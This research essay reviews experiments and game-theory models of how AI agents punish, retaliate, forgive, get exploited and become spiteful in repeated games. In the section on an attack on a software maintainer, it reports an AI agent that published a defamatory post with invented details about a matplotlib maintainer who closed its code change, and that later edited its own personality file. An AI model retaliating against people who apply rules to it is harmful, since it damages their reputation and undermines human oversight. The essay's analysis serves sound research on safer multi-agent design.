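Reasoning reduced cooperation in every model family. In a one-round public goods game, OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, while its reasoning model o1 contributed only 20% of the time. With reasoning, the contribution rate fell from 100% to 2% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 23% to 0% for DeepSeek's models, and only from 99% to 93% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

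The results on punishment are less consistent than the paper's abstract suggests. The OpenAI and Google reasoning models punished less in all three games, although one of the OpenAI differences could be due to chance. The DeepSeek and Claude reasoning models punished less in one game and more in the other two.

GPT-4o's choices are also hard to explain by anger. It punished a selfish player 98% of the time when it was an uninvolved observer, but only 13% of the time when it was the victim. An angry agent would presumably punish more often as the victim. GPT-4o seems to have applied a rule about how others should behave, much as Liu and colleagues' models did when they rejected any unequal split.

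Li and Shirado then put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. In groups with two of each model, GPT-4o initially cooperated 95% of the time and o1 20%, and the group's cooperation rate ended below 50%. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding on it.

In these mixed groups, willing cooperators were losing to free riders and gradually giving up, as people often do, which is the problem punishment is supposed to solve. But the repeated game had no punishment stage, so it cannot show whether fines would have changed o1's behaviour or stopped GPT-4o from giving up. The experiments that did include punishment mostly used groups of identical agents.

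### Talk, votes and written rules

Communication was the most important factor in Alsobay and colleagues' experiments with people, and it raised efficiency. Its effect was mixed in Madmoun and Lahlou's *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), in which four different models played a public goods game with punishment. With the usual multiplier of 1.6, communication raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184 to 128 tokens. Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that agents announcing cooperative intentions became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier of 4, communication raised contributions from 55% to 100%, and payoffs rose slightly, from 458 to 480 tokens.

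The payoff totals do not fit the ten rounds the paper describes, so their exact sizes are doubtful. Every group played with the punishment stage, so the experiment measures the effect of talking in groups that can already punish.

Madmoun and Lahlou also gave some agents written lessons from earlier games. After lessons from short prisoner's dilemmas, one agent decided to defect from the first round because it expected everyone else to defect, even though the others could now fine it. Another fined a player for contributing 10 tokens when others had contributed 12 to 15, citing a lesson that immediate punishment was crucial. The risk of a fine evidently does not deter an agent that has been taught cooperation is hopeless, and a lesson in favor of punishment can make an agent too strict.

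Agents may need to agree on what deserves punishment before they can punish well. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that live off a shared stock of fish. Each round, the agents decide how hard to fish, may give up some of their own resources to punish another agent, and propose and vote on a rule for the group. A run ends when the stock collapses or the first agent starves.

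When simple programs with fixed formulas played this game, the stock ran down faster after the researchers disabled punishment in round 15. They did not repeat this test with language models, so it is weak evidence about them. In the language-model groups, they removed the vote, the information about how well other agents were doing, or both. These groups could all punish, and they survived an average of 16.2 rounds with neither, 17.6 with only the information and 27.1 with only the vote. Being able to punish was therefore not enough to keep the groups going, and agreeing on a rule helped considerably.

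Language models may avoid personal punishment altogether when they write their own rules. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) had six agents running OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B debate and vote on rules in three simulated environments. In 30 runs, no agent proposed a rule that members should pay to punish one another. They did propose a 5% penalty on low contributions, a form of enforcement that doesn't require members to be angry.

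An automated search for good rules produced a harsher set for the public goods game. These rules told agents to contribute all 10 tokens every round and to spend 1 token punishing anyone who contributed less. Groups with these rules scored 0.47 on a measure that combined productivity, survival and free riding, compared with 0.38 for groups that wrote their own rules and 0.33 for groups with no rules. But if all agents obey the order to contribute everything, there is nobody to punish, so the order alone could explain the gain.

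When Niranjani and colleagues lowered the multiplier to 0.75, every contributed token destroyed value. The agents with imposed rules kept contributing and scored worst, at 0.48, while those that wrote their own rules scored 0.54. Punishment can similarly keep a harmful norm in place in Boyd and Richerson's model, though here the order to contribute may again have been enough to keep the agents contributing without punishment.

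### A leader with the power to fine

The main evidence from newer models concerns punishment by a leader. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney ran 4,320 games with GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each game had five agents and lasted 15 rounds. Every agent received 10 points a round, and one agent could fine the others without paying a fee. If nobody contributed or paid fines, the group earned 50 points a round. If everyone had contributed all their points and nobody had been fined, the group would have earned 125 a round, averaged over the experiment's three rates of return.

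When members could not pay the leader, Luna's groups earned 92.5 points under a leader told only to maximise its own payoff and 97.2 under one told to put the group's earnings first. The same change lowered the earnings of Haiku's groups from 83.3 to 65.6, so a developer cannot assume that telling the leader to put the group first will help the group. Every group had a leader who could impose fines, so the study does not show whether fining raised earnings.

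Current models seem to respond to punishment, though the evidence is limited. In groups that included a permanent free rider, Luna agents that had offered the leader a payment and received a fine contributed between 0.7 and 5.6 points more in the next round, depending on the leader's instructions and on whether everyone could see past behaviour. Haiku agents rarely made such offers, but those that did and were fined then contributed 2.5 to 3.1 points more. These agents may have been contributing little beforehand, in which case some increase was likely even without a fine.

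Giving one agent the power to punish also gives the others a reason to influence it. When payments were possible, Luna leaders given the purely selfish instruction fined free riders who offered nothing an average of 7.7 points, and those who offered something an average of 1.8. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reports that in games where agents elect their managers, managers who earn a wage for staying in office make private deals with voters.

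### Threat, fines and anger

The option to punish could affect a group through the threat of a fine or through the fines themselves, and an emotion could strengthen either effect. The experiments with language models mostly do not separate these effects.

The effect of the threat of punishment is easiest to measure in the first round, before anyone has been fined. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, people's contributions jumped in that round. The two studies that compare language-model groups with and without punishment concentrate on the final round. By then, an agent may have reacted to the threat, to its own fines and to nine rounds of other agents' reactions. A better test would state the punishment rule in the contribution prompt and report first-round contributions separately.

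Measuring the effect of fines requires some randomness, because agents that are fined differ from those that aren't. The software could cancel half of the fines at random without telling the punisher, and researchers could then compare the next contributions of agents whose fines were applied and agents whose fines were cancelled. This is easy to do with software agents and would remove the doubt about the increases in Luna's and Haiku's contributions.

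There is even less evidence about emotion. No published experiment appears to have varied only anger in a group of language-model agents that can punish. The position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* calls for tests of sanctions that vary the model, the make-up of the group and the method of enforcement. Such tests could also vary anger.

The missing experiment would use a current model whose internal activity researchers can steer, as Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some groups would play normally. In others, the researchers would steer agents towards anger only while the agents decide whether to punish a member that contributed less than they did. Steering them all the time could make them contribute less, as angry people did in Drouvelis and Grosskopf's experiment. A third set would get random vectors of the same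 strength, because Lin and colleagues found that random vectors shifted small models' choices about as much as emotion vectors did. Each set would play with and without the option to punish.

The groups should also include some agents that tend to free ride, as o1 did among copies of GPT-4o, because otherwise there may be nothing to provoke the angry agents.

Finally, the researchers would tell only some of the groups which agents are prone to anger. If Frank is right, those groups will contribute more from the first round, before anyone has paid a fine. If contributions rise only after the fines begin, the anger is not working as a credible threat, and the group has to pay fines to get more cooperation.

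## Whether punishers can be provoked, drawn into feuds or exploited

Even a well-founded threat to punish can do damage when agents make mistakes. If a network fault makes one agent miss a delivery, a partner that punishes every failure will punish it. The first agent, which meant no harm, may see the punishment as an attack and retaliate.

### One mistake between two retaliators

Tit-for-tat, the simplest retaliator, copies its partner's last move. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each earns 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. The players cooperate until one of them, A, defects by mistake. In the next round, B copies the defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They then swap roles every round, so each alternates between earning 5 and 0 and averages 2.5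 per round.

*Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) explains that players who follow fixed rules settle into a loop, and only another error gets them out. Two tit-for-tat players who each err with a small probability e per round have three possible loops: mutual cooperation, alternating defection and mutual defection.

- During mutual cooperation, an error by either player starts the alternation.
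- During mutual defection, an error by either player also starts the alternation.
- During the alternation, an error by the player about to defect restores mutual cooperation, and an error by the player about to cooperate brings mutual defection.

The pair therefore leaves each loop at the same rate, about 2e per round, and alternation leads equally often to mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Over a long game, the players spend half their time alternating and a quarter in each of the other two loops. While alternating, each player defects alone half the time, so all four outcomes are equally common and each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 per round. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out that two players choosing at random would earn the same.

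This result doesn't depend on the error rate, so making mistakes rarer only delays the decline. With errors in 1% of moves, about four in five ten-round games contain no error, but by round 50 the expected payoff has fallen to about 2.6.

Mistakes do more harm when players take turns, as agents that answer each other's messages usually do. According to *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), when two tit-for-tat players take turns, one mistaken defection makes both defect until the next mistake.

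### How much to forgive

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after its partner defects. A higher q ends feuds sooner, but if q is too high, defecting becomes profitable. The best q is the highest one that keeps defecting unprofitable.

A patient partner might defect once and then go back to cooperating. It gains T − R at once. In the next round it meets a defection with probability 1 − q, which reduces its payoff from R to S. The lapse doesn't pay if

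The condition (1 − q)(R − S) ≥ T − R is equivalent to q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

The partner might also defect in every round, which earns it T whenever the other player forgives and P otherwise. This doesn't pay if

qT + (1 − q)P ≤ R, or q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 1/2.

Both conditions hold only if q is at most one third. At that value, a mistake leads to two retaliatory defections on average (2/3 + (2/3)² + … = 2). With errors in 1% of moves, two players using this value cooperate 97% of the time and earn an average payoff of about 2.97 per round, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players.

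The philosopher Patrick Grim recounts how Nowak and Sigmund (1992) simulated a population of strategies with random errors. Near-constant defectors spread first, then a strategy close to tit-for-tat displaced them, and only then could generous tit-for-tat, a more forgiving strategy, take over. A forgiving agent may therefore do badly among many defectors but well once stricter agents have reduced their numbers.

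The forgiveness also has to be random. If an agent forgives every third defection on a fixed schedule, its partner can save its defections for those rounds.

Contrition is another remedy. A contrite agent that defects by mistake accepts one punishment without retaliating, which ends the exchange. Software agents can often check their own logs to see whether they were at fault. But contrition fails when the two agents disagree about what happened, for example because one sent a payment that the other never received.

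### Punishing the punisher

Feuds can also start when a fine hits a real free rider who wants revenge. *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) let players take revenge in the four-player game that Fehr and Gächter had used in 2000. Sixty students at Royal Holloway, University of London, played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. After each round of punishment, they learned who had punished them and could punish those people back at the same prices. Another 24 students played a version without counter-punishment.

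In groups that stayed together, players answered 30% of 91 punishments. In reshuffled groups, they answered 25% of 136.

| Average contribution (of 20 tokens) | No punishment | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting groups, retaliation possible | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Lasting groups, no retaliation | 6.4 | 14.8 |
| Reshuffled groups, retaliation possible | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Reshuffled groups, no retaliation | 6.9 | 10.4 |

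In reshuffled groups with retaliation, punishment raised contributions by about 40%, to an average of 5.0 tokens. The working paper reports an average of 3.8 and a rise of only 5%, but its three equal-sized sessions averaged 6.8, 2.5 and 5.8. The decline over time is clearer evidence of harm from retaliation. In groups that stayed together, contributions fell from about 12 tokens at the start to about 3 in the last round when students could retaliate, whereas students who couldn't retaliate still gave 12.5 in the last round.

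Punishment became rarer and less effective. Only 30% of the people punished in lasting groups contributed more afterwards, compared with 89% in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. One student handed out 77 punishment points without improving his group's cooperation, and eventually reduced his own contribution. Lasting groups earned less with punishment than without it in six of the ten rounds, and groups whose membership changed earned less in nine. The abstract of the published article, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008), also reports that cooperators became less willing to punish and that groups earned less than without punishment.

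At least 70% of punishments drew no retaliation, so fear of revenge probably did more damage than revenge itself. This favors an anger-like disposition in contributors, because an agent that doesn't calculate later losses will punish despite the risk. But free riders with the same disposition are more likely to take revenge.

Longer exchanges of punishment do more harm. Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair reported in 2007 that groups with five stages of unrestricted punishment contributed less than groups with a single stage, and earned less than groups with no punishment. In 2012, Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening linked feuds to disagreement about what each member should contribute. But revenge doesn't always destroy cooperation. Engelmann and Nikiforakis found high contributions in groups with retaliation.

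### Why a threshold does not stop a feud

Having agents ignore small offences may not prevent feuds. Suppose two agents each overlook any loss of up to 5 tokens and answer a larger one with a fine of equal size, paying the usual fee of 1 token for every 3 fined. A accidentally costs B 6 tokens, so B pays 2 to fine A 6. That fine is above A's threshold too, so A does the same to B. Every fine is as large as the original loss, so each one provokes another. Ten fines and their fees destroy 80 tokens.

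More generally, if each agent answers a loss of L with a fine of gL, the losses run L, gL, g²L and so on. They grow if g is above 1, stay the same if it equals 1, and shrink if it is below 1. If g is one half, for example, B takes only 3 tokens from A, and A ignores the loss.

People often choose a g of 1 or more. In Nikiforakis's groups that stayed together, 44% of those who hit back assigned as many points as they had received, and 41% assigned more. An agent trying only to get even can also escalate if it blames its opponent for the fees it paid to punish as well as for the fines it received.

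A feud stops if each reply is smaller than the loss that provoked it, and a threshold for replying helps by cutting off the last small replies. Limiting the number of replies works too. The Forgiver strategy defects once after its partner defects, then tries to cooperate again even if its partner has defected a second time. In *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, it earned high payoffs against copies of itself.

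Shortening the agents' memory doesn't stop feuds by itself. Agents playing tit-for-tat remember only one round and still feud, because each retaliation counts as a new offence. Limiting agents to one fine per offence requires a longer memory, since an agent has to know that it has already punished the offence, or that the fine it received was for something it did. Deleting old offences from the agents' notes is useful only once the feud is over.

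### What language models do after a defection

Akata, Schulz and colleagues tested forgiveness in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025). GPT-4 played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated from then on. Each player earned 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 10 and the other got nothing. After the first defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again. Changing the labels, the currency and the cover story made little difference.

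This looks like a grudge, but it also raised GPT-4's score to 90 points, compared with the 72 it would have got by forgiving the program at once. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in every round, which suggests greed. But it always cooperated with partners that never defected, so greed doesn't fully explain its behavior.

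The preprint *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 became forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the other player might make mistakes, and resumed cooperating in the third round. One sentence in a prompt may therefore prevent some feuds, but a dishonest agent could use it to excuse a deliberate defection.

Affonso measured how often newer models cooperated after their partner cooperated and after it defected. Generous tit-for-tat is in the last row for comparison.

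| Player | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 100% | 33.3% |

Affonso compares the Gemini 3 models to grim trigger, a strategy that never forgives a defection. Claude is more forgiving, but it would also have trouble recovering from a mistake. If two agents followed Claude's rates in every round, their long-run rate of cooperation, c, would satisfy c = 0.928c + 0.045(1 − c), which gives 38%. If they forgave a third of defections instead, the rate would be 82%.

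These rates probably exaggerate the danger, because they combine many games and opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed programs, some of which always defected, and it is sensible not to forgive those. A better test would count how often a model cooperates again with a partner that has clearly resumed cooperating, as Akata and colleagues did.

An agent that seems unforgiving may also just be repeating its own last move. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran 10,000 games in which each of five models played against copies of itself. A model's next move generally depended more on its own last move than on its partner's. Multiplying every payoff by the same number also changed how much the models cooperated, often in opposite directions for different models, though in theory it should make no difference. A developer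 who tests an agent's forgiveness with a few points at stake therefore can't assume the same result with thousands of dollars at stake.

A model can be made to sound more forgiving without acting that way. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered the internal activity of a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, towards forgiveness. Another model rated the steered model's answers as more forgiving, but the steered model's choices became less forgiving in several games, including one with costly punishment. In a game where it decided how much money to entrust to someone who had betrayed it, the steered model talked about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious sum of about $30.

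There is little evidence of full feuds between language models. The Qwen groups that played the public goods game took almost no revenge, though their prompts gave them little reason to.

### An attack on a software maintainer

The clearest case of apparent retaliation outside the laboratory had a human target. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used charting library matplotlib, closed a code change submitted by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, because the project requires a human who understands the change. According to his post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), the agent researched him and published a post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, the agent listed "Fight back" among its lessons. Tom's Hardware reported that it later apologised.

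The agent's anonymous operator denied having ordered the attack or read it before publication. In a follow-up post, which the AI Incident Database reprinted, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. Its instructions included not to stand down when right and not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you", but there was no instruction to take revenge.

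The case only partly fits an anger-like disposition. The agent treated a rejection as unfair and harmed the person responsible. But it gave up almost nothing by publishing a post, and the attack could have been calculated to pressure Shambaugh into accepting the code. Shambaugh had also committed no offence, since he had applied the project's rule. If an agent like this had the power to impose fines, it might well punish other agents for following rules it disliked.

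### What happens to agents that never punish

Removing an agent's disposition to punish would prevent such attacks, but it would encourage others to exploit the agent, for example by making very low offers in the ultimatum game.

Exploitation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can be harder to recognise. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies that force a fixed relationship between the two players' payoffs. An extortioner can use one to make sure that its gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is, say, three times its partner's gain:

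extortioner's payoff − 1 = 3 × (partner's payoff − 1).

With the usual payoffs, one such strategy is to cooperate with the following probabilities, depending on the last round.

| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

The partner's best reply is to cooperate in every round. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds on average and earns about 3.73 (41/11) per round, while the partner earns about 1.91 (21/11). An agent that learns only from its own payoff will tend towards this result, because each step towards full cooperation raises its payoff, although it raises the extortioner's by three times as much.

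The partner can refuse extortion by always defecting, which leaves both players with 1 per round. The partner then loses 0.91 per round and the extortioner loses 2.73, the same one-to-three ratio as in the public goods experiments. Refusing extortion is therefore a form of costly punishment, and an agent known to refuse would give a potential extortioner a reason to cooperate fairly.

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski reported in 2014 that people who played against extortionate programs held back some of their cooperation, which lowered their own earnings and lowered the programs' even more. The extortionate programs still earned more than each person they faced. But they earned less than generous programs earned with other people, because the people facing extortion were willing to lose money to resist it.

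Some language models would be easy to exploit. Llama 3.3 cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation, so a partner that detected this pattern would learn to defect. GPT-4 fully exploited its partner when it had information that the partner would keep cooperating.

Generous tit-for-tat limits such exploitation but does not prevent it. A constant defector earns 5 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, so it averages 2.33, less than the 3 it could earn by cooperating. The forgiving player averages only 0.67. An exploiter that wants to earn more will therefore start cooperating, but one that wants to hurt its partner may keep defecting.

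### Baiting and false reports

If an agent punishes predictably, others can control how it spends its resources. When a punisher pays 1 token to fine an offender 3, a provoker normally loses three times as much as the punisher, so baiting is a poor way to earn tokens. Baiting becomes attractive if the provoker can avoid the fine. If someone opens ten empty accounts and has each one break a rule, an agent that spends 4 tokens on punishing each offender loses 40 tokens, and the fines take nothing. A competitor might do this just before it and the agent bid for the same job.

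The models that Liu and colleagues tested punished even slight unfairness with little regard for the fee, so a provoker could push them into heavy spending. A cap on spending would limit the loss, but a provoker who knew the cap could exhaust it with small offences and then commit a large one unpunished. An agent could instead reserve part of its budget for serious offences and refuse to punish a target that has nothing to lose.

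A false report can lead a punisher to fine an innocent agent. The punisher pays a fee to do this, while the liar pays nothing. Even when nobody lies, most accusations can be false if free riding is rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 agents free ride, and that a reporting system reports 90% of free riders and wrongly reports 10% of contributors. That gives 45 correct reports and 95 false ones, so about two thirds of the fines fall on contributors.

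In the 16 cities studied by Herrmann and colleagues, each point of antisocial punishment was associated with a fall in contributions about 2.6 times as large as the rise associated with each point of punishment aimed at free riders. If that ratio applied to AI agents, punishment would raise contributions only if more than roughly 72% of fines hit real free riders.

A false report can start a feud. If B fines C because of a lie about C, C sees an unprovoked attack and fines B, which B takes as further proof of C's bad character. Contrition can't prevent the feud because neither agent believes it has done anything wrong, and forgiveness is slow to end it. To prevent such feuds, a system could require a signed record of the offence, or make accusers pay a deposit that they lose if the accusation proves false.

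Shambaugh's case suggests how such accusations could spread. According to The Decoder, about a quarter of commenters on the dispute sided with the agent. Shambaugh worried about what another AI system would conclude if it found the post while reviewing a job application.

### Which danger is larger

The prisoner's dilemma allows a rough comparison of the harm from feuds and from exploitation. The table shows long-run payoffs per round when every player makes a mistake on 1% of moves.

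| Strategy | Against its own kind | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Never punishes | 2.99 | 0.04 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1.02 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 2.97 | 0.69 |

If an agent meets only constant defectors and agents that use its own strategy, tit-for-tat earns more than never punishing once defectors make up about 43% of its partners. Generous tit-for-tat earns more once they make up about 3%. Feuds are therefore a strong argument against strict punishment in long games, but a weak one against forgiving punishment. The calculation leaves out fees, baiting and false reports, which all count against punishers, but it also leaves out any defectors that start cooperating because they fear punishment.

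An experiment could test whether punishers can be provoked, drawn into feuds or exploited by running groups of the same model in three versions. One version would never punish, one would punish strictly and one would forgive about a third of offences. Some groups would include an opponent trained to earn as much as possible for itself. Others would include an opponent rewarded for the group's losses and able to open new accounts and send false reports. The opponents would have to train against each version separately, because a fixed opponent might never find a given version's weakness. In every group, the software would reverse a small share of actions at random.

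The researchers would then compare each group's earnings, after fees and fines, with what the same version earns without an opponent. If the groups that never punish lose more to the selfish opponent than the forgiving groups lose to the provoker, exploitation is the larger danger for that model. How much this matters in practice depends on how often agents meet each kind of opponent, so developers would also need to record how many of their agents' real partners keep defecting and how many accusations are false.

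## When a disposition to punish becomes spite

Once others cooperate, a punisher that only wants cooperation has a reason to stop, but an agent that wants them to lose does not. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences for its own sake. They distinguish three kinds. A generally spiteful agent wants to harm others whatever they have done. A vengeful agent wants to harm those it thinks have wronged it or broken a norm. An agent with group-specific spite wants to harm members of a particular group, such as all software agents built by a rival company.

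By this definition vengeance is a form of spite, so spite overlaps with anger. But an anger-like disposition to punish is a pattern of behaviour, which an agent can have without wanting anybody to suffer. The agents trained by Tang and colleagues punish by a fixed rule, and their reward does not rise when the offender loses. An agent whose reward does rise might impose the same fine on the same free rider. If both could do more harm than deterrence needs, the rule-following agent would stop at its fine, while the vengeful one would continue for as long as it gained more from the offender's loss than it gave up to cause it.

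### How two spiteful agents ruin each other

Suppose agent i values its own payoff minus a fraction θ of agent j's:

uᵢ = xᵢ − θxⱼ.

Paying a fee to fine the other agent changes this utility by θ × fine − fee, so it is worthwhile when θ exceeds fee/fine. With a fee of 1 and a fine of 3, the threshold is one third. An agent with θ = 0.5 gains 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 from every fine it imposes, whatever the other agent contributed and whether or not it fines back. In a single round, two such agents therefore fine each other, and each loses 4 tokens (1 in fees and 3 in fines). They do this every round if they treat each round as the only one. If each can buy ten fines a round, each buys all ten and loses 40 tokens.

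These fines fall on contributors and free riders alike, so they give nobody a reason to contribute. Spite also makes contributing itself less attractive. In a two-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, each token contributed returns 0.8 to each player. A self-interested player loses 0.2 by contributing a token, but a player with θ = 0.5 loses 0.6, because it also counts half of the other player's 0.8 gain as a loss.

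The result is bad even by the agents' own spiteful standards. When both fine each other, each one's utility falls by 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2, whereas it would not have changed if neither had. Their situation is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means leaving the other agent alone. If they meet repeatedly, grim trigger can keep the peace when the weight δ on the next round satisfies

δ ≥ (θ × fine − fee)/(fine − θ × fee).

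For θ = 0.5 the threshold is only 0.2, so mildly spiteful agents that plan ahead could easily restrain themselves. For θ = 0.9 it is about 0.81, and at θ = 1 no amount of patience below 1 is enough. Even slight spite is dangerous when a weapon harms its target much more than its user. The beam in Hughes and colleagues' Harvest game takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the agent that fires it, so any θ above 0.02 makes firing it worthwhile.

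An envious agent, which minds only being behind, acts very differently. Suppose it is 10 tokens behind another agent and minds this enough to punish. Each token it spends on fines narrows the gap by 2, so it stops after spending 5, when the two are level. The two agents lose 20 tokens in total. Two envious agents that start level never fine each other.

Vengeance can resemble either deterrence or general spite, depending on what the agent counts as an offence. Let θ be 0 towards an agent that has done nothing wrong and 0.5 towards one that has. Only free riders then risk being fined, which is what a group needs. But if the agents also count being fined as an offence, one mistaken fine raises two agents' θ towards each other to 0.5, and each new fine keeps it there. Each can then lose 4 tokens per round, like two generally spiteful agents.

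Destroying payoffs is sometimes useful. *Stochastic ultimatum game* (2026) models players who divide a resource that can run down and recover. It calls an outcome spiteful when the proposer makes a low offer and the responder demands more. Such outcomes become common when the resource is depleted, because they stop the players from exploiting it further and let it recover. The benefit comes from leaving the resource alone, so a rule that temporarily closed it would achieve the same without spite.

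### How training could produce spite

Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training could make an agent spiteful. One is the commitment argument applied to spite, in which others give way to an agent because they know it will accept losses to hurt them. This works best in games like Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each gains less from driving on the more likely the other is to do so. If one driver is known to enjoy a crash, the other will usually swerve. Macé and colleagues note, though, that these models do not favour spiteful preferences when other agents cannot observe them. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton add in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* that the result favouring spite also weakens when a model does not restrict the strategies agents may use.

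Spite can also raise an agent's score directly, whatever other agents believe about it. If a developer keeps only the highest-scoring agent, an agent can win by lowering the others' scores. Suppose two agents lead with 31 and 30 tokens. The second can pay 1 token to take 3 from the first and win by 29 to 28, although both end up with fewer tokens. If the developer instead scores each agent by its own payoff minus the average payoff of the others, the incentive depends on group size. In a group of n agents, the same fine changes the punisher's score by 3/(n − 1) − 1, which is a gain of 2 with two agents, a gain of 0.5 with three, no change with four, and a loss in larger groups. Picking a single winner is therefore riskier than comparing agents with an average, because fining the closest rival can secure the win in a group of any size.

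This argument is sound for agents that learn to maximise such a score, but there is little evidence of how often spite results. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists as largely unanswered the question of whether relative rewards make agents more prone to conflict. In the donor game that Vallinder and Hughes ran, some groups learned to cooperate even though only the highest earners survived each generation. But the survivors passed on written strategies, with no retraining of the models, so the experiment provides little evidence about training.

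Imitation is probably the most important route to spite for language models. An agent trained to copy people who retaliate even when they gain nothing from it may learn to want retaliation. Macé and colleagues cite a review of revenge by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand (2019), which suggests that people seldom take revenge to deter. When people decide how severely to punish, they pay more attention to whether the punishment fits the offence than to whether it will prevent another. Negotiators also tend to overestimate how far one side's gain must be the other's loss, and an agent that copied this mistake would see potential partners as rivals.

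The remaining route is faulty generalisation, in which an agent learns a tendency that worked in training and applies it where it does harm. Macé and colleagues illustrate this with grim trigger. Suppose training produces a group in which everyone contributes because everyone would punish a free rider. In the four-player game, any fine above 12 tokens is enough to deter free riding, so an agent that would fine a free rider 13 tokens earns the same reward as one that would ruin it. Neither has to punish, so nothing in training corrects the harsher agent. The difference appears only after deployment, perhaps when a network fault makes a contributor look like a free rider.

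Macé and colleagues offer this as a toy example. In real training, agents try random actions, so some offences do happen and an excessive response can lower the punisher's own reward. The pricing programs trained by Calvano and colleagues, for example, learned to forgive a price cut. A developer could teach restraint more reliably by having the software commit occasional offences throughout training. But if wanting to harm offenders is simpler for a network to represent than working out which punishments increase its reward, as Macé and colleagues suggest it might be, some excessive punishment could remain even then.

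An agent may also change after training. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh was allowed to rewrite its own personality file. Shambaugh reports in his later post on The Shamblog that the operator did not know when the instruction not to stand down had been added to the file. He thinks the file was most likely a mixture of the operator's text and the agent's edits. If so, testing the model before deployment would not have been enough, because the instructions that shaped its behaviour were added later.

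### Punishing someone who will never know

Fehr and Gächter's students fined strangers they would never meet again, but the strangers learned of the fines, so the students may have wanted to teach them a lesson for the benefit of others. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) removed that possibility in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* by letting people punish somebody who would never find out.

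In their experiment, a punisher and a bystander each entrusted 5 Swiss francs to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied each sum by a number from 2 to 6. The trustee then returned 0%, 25% or 50% of one player's multiplied sum to that player, and a computer decided what the other got back. The punisher then received another 5 francs and could spend any of it to reduce the trustee's payoff by twice the amount spent.

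In the open condition, the trustee received a message about any punishment. In the hidden condition, the trustee was not told about punishment and could not work it out from the final payment, because they did not know the multiplier or what the computer had returned. The punishers knew all this and had to pass a quiz on it. In a control condition, the computer made both returns, so the trustee was not to blame for either.

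Each of 111 young men played 54 such games as the punisher, each time with different people. They punished unfair returns more than fair ones even when the trustee would never know. Unfairness increased victims' spending on punishment by 0.99 in the open condition and 0.74 in the hidden one, measured in Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size. Punishers who had only watched the bystander being cheated also punished in secret, but less. In the hidden condition, punishers spent more when the trustee had chosen to return nothing than when the computer had, so a dislike of the trustee's higher earnings cannot fully explain the hidden punishment.

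The extra punishment in the open condition is weaker evidence of deterrence, because a punisher might want the offender to know only because knowing hurts. Hidden punishment doesn't prove vengeance either. In ordinary life, people who are punished nearly always find out, so the men may have been following a habit that usually deters. But a habit that continues when it cannot deter anyone wastes resources just as vengeance does, so a developer needs to know about it.

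### The same test for an AI agent

Li and Shirado used a game that a developer could adapt. Two players start with 100 points, and each can give the other 50, which the game doubles to 100. If the model gives and its partner doesn't, the model has 50 points left and the partner has 200. The model can then take points from the partner, giving up 1 point for every 5 it takes.

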